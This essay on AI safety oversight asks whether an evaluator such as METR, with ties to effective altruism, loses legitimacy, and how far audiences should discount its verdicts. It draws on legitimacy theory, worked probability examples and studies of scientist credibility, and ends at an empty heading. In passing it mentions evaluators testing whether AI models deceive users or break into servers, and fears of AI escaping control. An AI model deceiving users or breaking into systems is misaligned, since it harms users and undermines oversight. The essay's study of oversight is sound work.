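# How a safety overseer's ties to a movement affect whether their oversight is accepted

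## What makes a safety overseer legitimate, and what counts as a movement affiliation?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that AI companies, including his own, let outside evaluators work inside them and check their safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he named METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, as the kind of evaluator he had in mind. Within days, critics argued that METR could not be a real check on Anthropic because its staff and funding had ties to the company and to Coefficient Giving, a large funder linked to the effective altruism movement.

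A safety overseer is a person or body that judges whether a technology or company is safe enough. Examples include regulators, advisory panels, company boards and outside evaluators like METR. Many of them have no power to compel anyone, so their usefulness depends on whether others accept their verdicts. But people willing to spend a career checking a dangerous technology often come from communities that already worry about it, and opponents can cite those ties whenever a verdict goes against them.

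### Being legitimate and being seen as legitimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "legitimate". In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe in it, whether from habit, devotion to a leader or trust in legal procedure. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate only if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe.

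The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed one such standard. An authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. An AI company already has reason not to release a dangerous model, so on Raz's test an evaluator deserves authority over that decision if the company would make fewer bad releases by following the evaluator's verdicts than by trusting its own staff. The evaluator's friends and donors matter under this test only if they make its verdicts worse.

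Stephens, Azizzadeh and Au (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, also distinguish being legitimate from looking legitimate, noting that speeding is illegal whether or not anyone catches the driver. In the research they reviewed on companies' carbon cuts, most work studied how legitimate the cuts looked, and much less studied whether the cuts matched what society expected. The speeding analogy is a little too simple, as they partly concede. Speed limits are written down, but nobody has written down how many friends an evaluator may have at the company it tests, and the people affected may not hold the same values.

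An overseer can therefore have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Everyone might trust an evaluator with unobjectionable connections even though its tests are useless, while a very good evaluator might have no one's trust.

Sociologists who study organisations mostly treat legitimacy as a matter of perception. They usually start from Mark Suchman's 1995 definition, which describes legitimacy as a widely shared belief that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within "some socially constructed system" of norms, values and beliefs. That system can differ between audiences, so norms that make a body look proper to AI researchers may make it look peculiar to a Senate committee.

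Suchman later co-wrote a review, *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), that tightens the definition. It drops "desirable", which invites confusion with status and reputation, but keeps the idea of appropriateness. This suits oversight, since a company can accept an inspector it doesn't much like. The review also distinguishes four states an organisation can be in: accepted (nobody is questioning it), proper (it was questioned and passed), debated and illegitimate. METR has clearly been in the debated state since September 2026.

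In research on scientific advice, Cash, Clark and colleagues argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that advice influences decisions only when it is sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Advice is credible when the audience thinks the information meets scientific and technical standards. It is salient when it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate when the audience thinks the process was unbiased and fair and took account of different parties' values and concerns, which is a narrower definition than Suchman's.

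An overseer's perceived legitimacy is the degree to which an audience accepts that the overseer has the right to judge and judges properly. It therefore includes both credibility and legitimacy as Cash and colleagues use those terms.

*Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on communicating during eruptions, counts more than 30 case studies behind the framework. The 2002 version draws on water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. These cases are decent evidence that advice fails when one of the framework's properties is missing, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for an AI evaluator. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the framework to expert panels, which look more like overseers than the earlier cases do.

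The framework is best at explaining how a movement tie enters the argument. A senator cannot rerun a test of whether a model deceives its users. Cash and colleagues observe that people in this position judge credibility "by proxy", looking at the process, who took part and the record of the organisations involved. A movement tie is a fact about who took part, and a layperson can easily understand it.

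An overseer's affiliations can also make the process seem less fair, even when nobody disputes the findings. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that too few scientists from those countries were taking part. Obvious remedies can backfire. Keeping outsiders away from the experts may make the science look purer but lead the excluded sceptics to conclude that the process was rigged.

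### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the movement grew quickly in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online groups, with causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

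Some effective altruists are longtermists, which means they think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Longtermists who also believe that advanced AI might wipe out humanity or escape its control will put AI near the top of their list. This is roughly how a movement known for malaria charities came to fund AI research.

The rationalist community is a related group that took up the subject earlier. It grew up around LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members are interested in correcting errors of reasoning and have long worried about machines smarter than people. Many people belong to both groups, but each group also has members who don't belong to the other.

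Much of the money came through Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Scribner reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety teams, because they thought AI could do enormous good and enormous harm. *Time* magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. As a result, grant-makers, company safety staff and outside testers often know one another.

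The label is also more damaging than it once was. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's best-known advocate until his fraud conviction.

### How strong is the tie?

A movement affiliation is a tie to a community like these, and some ties show far more than others. Ranked by how strongly each one indicates that a person shares the movement's commitments, they run roughly like this:

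1. Declared membership. The person says they belong, or has publicly taken a pledge that marks members.
2. Funding. The movement's money pays for the person's work.
3. Past employment at one of the movement's organisations.
4. Friendship with, or marriage to, people in the movement.
5. Agreement with a conclusion that the movement also holds.

The order is debatable, and it would change if it were based on influence rather than conviction. A funder who can end a grant has more influence over an overseer than any pledge does, and a spouse may have more than either.

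METR's known ties fall mostly in the middle of the list. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded, and to prominent METR employees who once held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Unlike the other ties, these connect METR to the companies it evaluates, so they would raise a question of conflict of interest (a personal stake that could distort judgement) even without any link to effective altruism.

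Agreement is the weakest tie on the list, and people regularly mistake it for declared membership. In mid-September 2026, several AI leaders called for slower development, citing catastrophic risk. The US Defense Department responded by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Yet Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist. The reasoning seems to be that anyone who shares effective altruists' view that AI could be catastrophic must be one of them, but people can hold that view without belonging to the movement.

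Sharing a movement's belief is stronger evidence of affiliation when few people outside the movement hold it. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Most of those people don't belong to the movement, so holding that belief is weak evidence of affiliation. More distinctive views, such as a willingness to put distant generations ahead of most present needs, are somewhat better evidence because far fewer outsiders share them.

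Someone who never uses the movement's label may still have funding, former colleagues and friends from it, and Anthropic's early history is a fair example. The lack of a declared affiliation is therefore weak evidence of independence, and it is sensible to check for these other ties.

### Three charges, three audiences

Critics of an affiliated overseer tend to make several complaints at once. It helps to separate three of them, because different evidence bears on each.

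One charge is that shared beliefs slant an overseer's verdict by influencing what it looks for and how it reads ambiguous results, without anyone giving an order. Bass (2026), in a post on X, describes METR, its funders and other AI safety groups as an "ideological monoculture" whose people move between organisations. Critics disagree about the direction of the slant. Bass expects METR to protect Anthropic's growth, arguing that METR's funders' wealth depends on Anthropic stock. Officials in the Trump administration think that people with EA ties exaggerate the danger of AI, including Anthropic's. An evaluator could have both faults, but they would lead to different errors, which anyone can look for in its published work.

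Another charge is that somebody controls the overseer, meaning that they can block or edit a verdict, or punish the overseer for it. The evidence for this lies in the terms of the work. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor edits after its comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour but doesn't rule out control, since even an unused veto can influence a writer. METR expects different terms in future.

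Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet these requirements while sharing all of the founders' philosophical beliefs.

The remaining charge is that the overseer's values are alien to the public. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the campaign for AI safety grow out of a deep-seated and "pretty dystopian" ideology. The movement's make-up lends this charge some support. In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white and 68.8% were male, with an average age of about 32. Those figures don't show that anyone's values are wrong, or even unusual. But whether something is safe *enough* is partly a question of values, because no measurement can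 determine how much risk a society should accept for a faster cure for cancer, and it is reasonable to ask why one small group should decide that for everybody. The charge is much weaker against findings of fact, such as whether a model broke into a server during a test, because those don't depend on what the tester thinks about future generations.

Deephouse and colleagues revive an old distinction between performance challenges, which claim that an organisation does its job badly, and value challenges, which claim that the job or its purpose is wrong. Complaints about slant and control are performance challenges, so an overseer can answer them with better methods and contracts. Those remedies will do little against the complaint about alien values, which is a value challenge.

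Some objections to an overseer have nothing to do with movements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can dismiss them whenever it likes. These objections would still apply if none of those employees had ever heard of effective altruism.

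Which charge does the most damage depends on the audience, and the most important audiences are industry, policymakers and the public. Industry can judge the technical work for itself, but it has a financial stake in the result. Policymakers usually can't judge the work, and they need an overseer whose findings can withstand opponents' attacks. Most of the public will never read an evaluation and must rely on the overseer's reputation. Cash and colleagues found that audiences judge the same advice by different standards, but also that people are readier to accept advice that others already accept, so an overseer that loses one audience's trust can lose another's too. In the autumn of 2026, the three audiences differed widely. Anthropic was giving a METR team access close to an employee's, the president was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and most Americans were telling pollsters that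 they took the danger seriously.

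## When is it reasonable to discount a verdict because of who gave it?

Suppose an evaluator with ties to effective altruism reports that a new AI model is unsafe. A senator who can't rerun the tests has only the verdict and some facts about the people who gave it. Discounting the verdict means giving it less weight because of a suspected motive or slant in its source. This is sometimes clearly sensible, as when a car dealer vouches for a gearbox. It is harder to decide how much to discount, which depends on what the senator thinks has gone wrong with the verdict.

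### Honest but wrong, or not honest

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with knowledge bias sees only part of the truth, perhaps because all their jobs and friends have been on one side of the issue. A speaker with reporting bias knows the truth but doesn't say it, perhaps because the audience would dislike hearing it.

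*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment the three researchers ran. Participants read about a small western town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The description left participants neutral between the two. They then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side. The experimenters varied whether his past tied him to industry or to environmental groups, and whether his audience was company workers or environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

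When the lawyer had an environmental past, participants thought his background strongly influenced his position. They judged him sincere but thought he had a skewed view of the facts, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer with an industry past who took the same side. When he took the environmental side in front of people who already agreed with it, participants thought he was insincere, and he was again less persuasive.

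An evaluator with movement ties is fairly similar to the environmental lawyer, whose sincerity didn't stop people from discounting what he said. Vouching for an evaluator's integrity answers only a charge of reporting bias. The complaint that METR belongs to an "ideological monoculture" is about knowledge bias, so proving that every METR employee is honest wouldn't answer it.

Wood explains the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners are less inclined to think the facts led a speaker to say something if they can think of another reason for saying it. They are more inclined to think so if the speaker's background or audience should have discouraged the statement.

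Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 how much more persuasive people can be when they argue against their own interest. They had students read a statement from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, arguing that prosecutors should have either more power or less. The criminal had little effect when he argued for less. But when he argued for stronger law enforcement he was very persuasive, as a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly also recounts, and he did at least as well as the prosecutor. By the same logic, an evaluator that a sceptic considers alarmist should be most believable when it clears a model.

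These experiments are suggestive, but I wouldn't lean on them for the size of either effect in real disputes.

These studies involve invented people and low stakes, and Wood points out that few of them checked what listeners had expected the speaker to say. In one that did, Koeske and Crano (1968) found that a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. So a known slant may reduce a speaker's influence less than arguing against that slant increases it. Wood also suspected that this increase would disappear among listeners who strongly disagree with the message, since they won't accept that the facts could have led anyone to it.

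### How much should a suspicion cost?

Probability theory gives a standard for judging whether the listeners' responses in the experiments were reasonable. A small example shows how it works.

If 20 of 100 AI systems are unsafe, one picked at random has a 20% chance of being unsafe before testing. A neutral evaluator that is right 90% of the time will condemn 18 of the 20 unsafe systems and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 26 condemned systems, 18 are unsafe, so a verdict of "unsafe" raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 69%. The evaluator is nine times as likely to say "unsafe" about an unsafe system as about a safe one (90% against 10%). This likelihood ratio of nine measures how strong the verdict is as evidence.

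Suppose the audience thinks the evaluator is an alarmist who half the time says "unsafe" regardless of the evidence, and otherwise judges properly. Such an evaluator would call 19 of the 20 unsafe systems unsafe, but also 44 of the 80 safe ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.73, and a verdict of "unsafe" raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to only 30%.

An alarmist's verdict of "safe" should not be discounted. The alarmist never says "safe" automatically, so that verdict must be based on the evidence. The alarmist clears 1 unsafe system and 36 safe ones, so a system it clears has a 3% chance of being unsafe, the same as one cleared by the neutral evaluator. A senator who dismisses everything an alarmist says is therefore making a mistake, because only a verdict of "unsafe" should be discounted.

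Knowledge bias may work differently. An evaluator with a skewed picture might examine the evidence every time but treat every ambiguous result as alarming, so a system it calls safe probably is. If it catches 99% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 40% of safe ones, an "unsafe" verdict raises the chance of danger to 38%, while a "safe" verdict lowers it to 0.4%, well below the chance that would remain after a neutral evaluator's "safe" verdict.

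The "half the time" in the example is the audience's guess, but an evaluator's past verdicts can partly test it. With these numbers, a neutral evaluator would condemn 26% of systems and the automatic alarmist 63%. The test isn't decisive, because nobody knows the true share of unsafe systems, and an evaluator that companies call in only for their most worrying models should condemn a larger share.

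### Suspected from both sides

METR's ties expose it to suspicion of both protecting Anthropic and exaggerating the danger. The same arithmetic applies to either suspicion, and to a mixture in which the evaluator automatically says "unsafe" a quarter of the time and "safe" another quarter.

| What the audience suspects | Chance of danger after "unsafe" | Chance of danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
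| Nothing | 69% | 3% |
| Alarmism: "unsafe" regardless, half the time | 30% | 3% |
| Closeness to the company: "safe" regardless, half the time | 69% | 13% |
| Both: each verdict regardless, a quarter of the time | 37% | 10% |

If the two suspicions belong to different people, METR is in a better position than it seems, because one group of critics has no reason to discount its conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. When one person holds both suspicions, the likelihood ratio is 2.33 for either verdict, so that person gives both verdicts less than full weight. METR also can't gain credibility with this person by speaking against its interest, because they don't know which verdict serves its interest.

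The direction of a source's bias matters because a reader who knows it can correct for it. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral parties. Someone who knows that an estimate came from the seller's friend can lower it a little. If the source is a friend of both buyer and seller, there is no obvious correction, so it is sensible to rely on the estimate less.

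A critic can coherently suspect METR of both alarmism and capture, but it is easy to apply the two suspicions unfairly. The critic might call METR alarmist whenever it calls a model unsafe and captured whenever it calls one safe, applying the full "half the time" discount in each case. The chance of danger would then be 30% after "unsafe" and 13% after "safe". Those figures fit an evaluator that ignores the evidence two-thirds of the time, which is much worse than either accusation alone. A fair critic has to decide how likely each fault is before seeing the verdict.

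### When several evaluators agree

People who doubt one evaluator can ask another. If two neutral evaluators work separately and both say "unsafe", the chance of danger rises to 95%. But agreement is weaker evidence when the evaluators belong to the same network.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can sensibly choose between experts who disagree, and warns against simply counting how many are on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a hundred of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even if the guru is usually right, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

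This can hold even for followers who sometimes disagree. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees 80% of the time whether the first expert is right or wrong adds no evidence, and the same is true of someone who agrees 40% of the time regardless. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

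A shared outlook can do the same damage without a guru. Suppose that half the time a network's common assumptions lead all its evaluators to say "unsafe", and that otherwise they judge independently with 90% accuracy. One verdict of "unsafe" raises the chance of danger to 30%, as before. Two raise it to 31%, but three bring it back to 30%, because unanimity suggests that the shared assumptions produced the verdicts. Three unconnected evaluators, each with a separate 50% chance of being led to "unsafe" by their own assumptions, would have raised it to 56%.

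In this example, a split verdict is much more alarming than a unanimous "unsafe". If two of the three evaluators say "unsafe" and one says "safe", their shared assumptions can't have determined the answers, and the chance of danger is 69%. No real network is this simple, but an affiliated group has some reason to let its disagreements show if it wants outsiders to believe it.

Goldman thinks that even when X and Y know each other, Y's opinion adds weight if Y ran a separate experiment, or if Y heard X's reasons, looked hard for objections X had missed, and found that those objections failed. Two evaluators with the same funder can meet that standard, but the audience needs some reason to believe they have met it, and a novice looking at two organisations with overlapping staff may not have one.

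On factual questions, agreement from someone unlike us raises our confidence more than agreement from someone like us, according to a Macmillan social psychology textbook that cites Goethals and Nelson (1973). We worry that people like us have picked up the same faulty information. Similarly, an "unsafe" verdict from METR would gain more credibility if a tester with no ties to effective altruism agreed with it than if another group with METR's background did.

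### Isn't this just attacking the person?

Logic textbooks usually list the *ad hominem*, a reply that attacks the speaker instead of the claim, as a fallacy. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the standard types. The abusive type is an attack on someone's character or intellect, the *tu quoque* is a charge that critics do what they criticise, and the circumstantial type is an allegation that a position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Dismissing overseers' verdicts because "they're effective altruists" is normally a circumstantial attack.

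Hitchcock denies that there is a distinct ad hominem fallacy. His view is appealing because, as *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out, casting doubt on something a person asserts on their own say-so is a reply to a statement, not to an argument. METR's reliability is at issue if it announces that a model is unsafe and asks people to take its word for it. But if it publishes records of the model breaking into a server and argues from them, its friendships have no bearing on whether the argument works.

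The philosopher Douglas Walton takes a middle position. According to Scientific American, he thinks fallacies such as the *ad hominem* are better understood as corruptions of good arguments. For bias, the good argument would be that a biased person deserves less trust on matters where we depend on their word. We corrupt that argument if we conclude that we needn't look at their evidence, or that what they say is false.

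Even if an evaluator's warning is worthless as evidence, that is no reason to conclude that it is false. An evaluator who says "unsafe" every time leaves the chance of danger at 20%, where it started. An "unsafe" verdict would be evidence of safety only if the evaluator condemned safe systems more often than unsafe ones, and hardly anyone accuses METR of that.

Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even when people recognise that it is irrelevant. A senator could sincerely agree that an evaluator's politics don't affect a server log and still trust the log less.

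Goldman treats interests and biases as legitimate evidence, and often as some of the easiest for a novice to get. He cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of reports on new cancer drugs. When nonprofit organisations had paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% when drug companies had paid. This difference doesn't prove that the companies' researchers got anything wrong, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

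It is also evidence about commercial money, so it doesn't automatically support critics of affiliated evaluators. In the cancer study, the nonprofits were the comparison group. METR is a nonprofit, and its critics complain partly that nonprofit money can come with a slant too. That could well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

Under Goldman's fairly strict rule, a novice may trust one expert over a rival on grounds of bias when there is excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the preferred expert, and no other basis for choosing between them. In AI oversight, the rival is often the company that built the model, which has a large financial stake in the answer. Someone who rejects METR's warning because of its ties but accepts the company's assurance is trusting one interested party over another.

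Goldman thinks that a bias running through a whole field matters more than one person's financial interest, partly because outsiders have trouble seeing it. If a community leaves out certain viewpoints, it may fail to collect some kinds of evidence or to see why they matter. A research community may also overstate its findings to outsiders to protect its funding. A novice who looks for a second opinion inside such a field will get the same bias. This argument, which doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest, is the best philosophical support for critics of effective altruism's role in AI safety.

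### Did the belief come before the membership?

People often join a movement because of what they already believe, though the examples so far have assumed that the movement shapes the belief. A person may study advanced AI, conclude that it could be catastrophic, and then join the people who are trying to do something about it. Lung doctors who join anti-smoking campaigns have seen what smoking does, and it would be silly to ignore them on lung cancer because of the campaign. If people join because of the evidence, treating their affiliation as a source of error seems to penalise them for having examined that evidence.

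This is a good objection, and it is probably right for some people, but it fits others less well. Effective altruism attracted many people through malaria charities and animal welfare, and those who came to fear AI after joining acquired that belief among friends who already held it. Excellent arguments may have persuaded them, but they can't have joined because of a belief they didn't yet have. An evaluator's dated writings and job history may show whether the belief or the membership came first.

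Even where the belief did come first, the objection doesn't show that the evaluators are representative, because selection can leave a group badly unrepresentative without biasing any of its members. For example, 1,000 capable people might study some ambiguous evidence about AI, and 100 of them might come away alarmed and join the movement. If every safety evaluator comes from those 100, all the evaluators will be alarmed, even though no one has distorted their thinking. A senator who consults them will never hear from the 900 who studied the same evidence and were not alarmed.

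Self-selection affects AI companies as well as safety evaluators. People who think the danger is small are presumably more willing to build AI products or invest in them, so an AI company's confidence in its own safety partly reflects who chose to work there. Anyone who discounts evaluators' judgments for this reason should also discount those of the company's engineers.

It also helps to separate what an evaluator believed beforehand from what the tests showed. Suppose an honest evaluator starts out thinking a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, while the senator starts at 20%. A test then produces a result four times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one. The evaluator's estimate should rise to 80% and the senator's to 50%. If the evaluator reports only "80%, unsafe", much of that number reflects the evaluator's starting belief. The senator can leave that belief out if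 the report gives the test result and how strongly it indicates that the system is unsafe.

Whether the senator should leave out the evaluator's 50% depends on where it came from. If it rests on years of relevant evidence that the senator hasn't seen, the senator has good reason to move towards it. If it rests on arguments the senator has already considered, or on the general opinion of the evaluator's friends, moving towards it would count the same thing twice. The selection objection is therefore stronger when the affiliated person can explain what convinced them than when they can only say that everyone they respect agrees.

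### When the evidence can be checked

These discounts all apply to testimony, which people need only when they can't see for themselves. If a senator's staff can watch a model deceive a user, and can repeat the test and get the same result, the evaluator's opinion and slant matter very little.

Partial checking helps as well. If the risk of exposure led the alarmist in the earlier example to say "unsafe" automatically only a tenth of the time, rather than half, a verdict of "unsafe" would raise the chance of danger to 54% instead of 30%. The audience can benefit without checking every result, as long as it believes that somebody competent could and would check. This is one reason for evaluators to publish their evidence.

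Most novices can't do much of this checking themselves because they lack the experts' training. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to handle conflicting experts, assessing the issue and assessing the experts, and notes that Goldman and his successors considered the first extremely unpromising. But novices have some options between redoing the experts' work and judging experts by their associations.

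A novice can watch experts argue. Goldman suggests that if one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never manages to reply, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't follow every step. He admits that this is delicate, because a polished debater can look better informed than they are. Still, how an evaluator handles the actual dispute is better evidence about the evaluator than a list of its donors.

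Another way to judge an expert is to wait and see whether their predictions come true. Almost nobody can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right demonstrates expertise to people who could never have made them. Goldman thinks track records like this may be the novice's best evidence. An AI evaluator can build a track record by correctly predicting what models will do after release. However, a warning about a rare catastrophe may go untested for years, and a warning that leads a company to fix the problem will look wrong afterwards.

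Whether people look at the evidence depends partly on how much they care about the issue. Chaiken (1980) found that readers highly involved in an issue responded to the number of arguments in a message and not to how likable the speaker was. This is indirect evidence, because likability isn't the same as bias, but it suggests that publishing test results will do more to persuade a company's engineers, or a senator drafting a bill, than to persuade a voter who reads one headline about effective altruists.

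Outsiders can confirm that every result an evaluator published is accurate and still not know which tests it decided against running, or which results it left out because it thought them too dull. What the evaluator looks for can therefore be slanted even when all its findings are correct, which is a particular concern when the evaluator has ties to a movement. Critics who suspect such a slant will learn more from the list of planned tests the evaluator made before seeing any results than from rechecking the results.

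## Do scientists lose credibility when they take sides?

Many scientists stay out of policy debates because they expect the public to trust them less if they join in. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this expectation in an experiment, published in 2017. They recruited 1,235 Americans, a nationally representative sample according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work.

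The post came in six versions. In the most neutral, Wilson described new evidence about climate change. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. Readers found him about equally credible in all of these, one of Kotcher's co-authors writes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

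This was mild advocacy. Participants never saw the interview itself, and they rated every version of the post as more scientific than political. The result is good evidence that Americans will accept a climate scientist having opinions about climate policy, but much weaker evidence about anything that looks partisan.

### When a policy proposal is costly

Nuclear power may have hurt Wilson's credibility because it is controversial. Several of the same researchers tested that idea the following year in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They had 2,453 American adults read a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The piece either described only the dangers or also made a proposal. Some proposals were mild, such as a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants. Others were meant to be controversial, such as a law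 requiring every American to get a flu shot each year.

Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the dangers alone. The controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and the ones on marijuana and climate change made no reliable difference. None of the milder proposals detectably lowered his credibility, and two raised it by a little under 0.3 points each.

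Controversy can't be the whole explanation. Participants thought the climate proposal almost as controversial as the flu shots (3.51 versus 3.64 on a five-point scale), yet it didn't reduce Wilson's credibility. Perhaps people mind more when a proposal would force something on them personally, as a compulsory injection would, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Advocacy can help a scientist's credibility on an easy topic. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a professor's article on replacing garden tiles with plants. One version gave only facts. In the other, the professor told everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more concerned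 about society. The gain was tiny, with all the averages between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven. Advocacy tended to help the professor with readers who worried about climate change and to hurt him with those who didn't.

### Endorsing a candidate

Backing a politician is different from recommending a policy. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 American adults a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

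Learning of *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden made Trump supporters rate the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower on giving well-informed advice and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. (A standard deviation measures how spread out answers are. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Biden supporters rated the journal slightly better informed, by 0.11, but no less biased. Neither group measurably changed its view of whether Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic better.

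The endorsement affected what Trump supporters chose to read as well as how they answered survey questions. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had.

Some of the distrust spread to scientists who had endorsed nobody. Trump supporters' trust that American scientists in general are well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their trust that those scientists are unbiased fell by 0.16. These effects are small, but they give other members of a profession a reason to care when one prominent institution takes sides. *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, published in The Conversation, describes a separate study of journal endorsements that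 also found a fall in trust in science, most of all among conservatives.

Zhang had asked people beforehand how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed someone. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This roughly matches the probability calculations in the previous section, because news that people already know shouldn't change their minds much. By the same logic, an overseer should lose more trust when critics uncover a tie than when they repeat one that everybody knew about. But Zhang couldn't assign expectations at random, so those who expected an endorsement may have differed in other ways.

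### Disliking the verdict first

People can distrust an expert because of how the expert behaves, but they can also dislike a conclusion and therefore decide that its author isn't much of an expert.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, using a sample of 1,500 American adults (The Journalist's Resource, *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*). Participants had to advise a friend on whether a book's author seemed to be a trustworthy expert. The author always had strong credentials, including a doctorate from a major university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only his conclusion about a disputed risk, such as climate change or the carrying of concealed handguns.

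When a scientist warned that climate change was dangerous, 88% of people with egalitarian and communal values accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualistic values. Both sides were willing to trust a scientist who agreed with them, and Kahan told UPI (2010) that it would be wrong to describe this as one side believing science and the other distrusting it.

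This weakens the case that an overseer could win over critics by cutting its ties to a movement. If an executive's real objection is to the verdict of "unsafe", the overseer's friendships are just an excuse, and without them the executive would probably find another. Defenders of affiliated overseers can also fairly ask critics whether they raised the tie before or after they heard the verdict.

Kahan's theory predicts that telling the public what most scientists think will drive opposing camps further apart. Van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion* that this prediction has mostly failed. If so, people's values influence whom they regard as an expert but don't stop them from listening to experts whose views they dislike.

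It is sometimes rational to judge a source by its message. Someone who is unsure whether a thermometer works should doubt it if it reads 40 degrees in a snowstorm. Zhang points out that economists' models of rational belief predict that people will treat news sources the same way. But a person with badly mistaken beliefs who judges sources this way will distrust the ones that could correct them.

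### Affiliations that people assume

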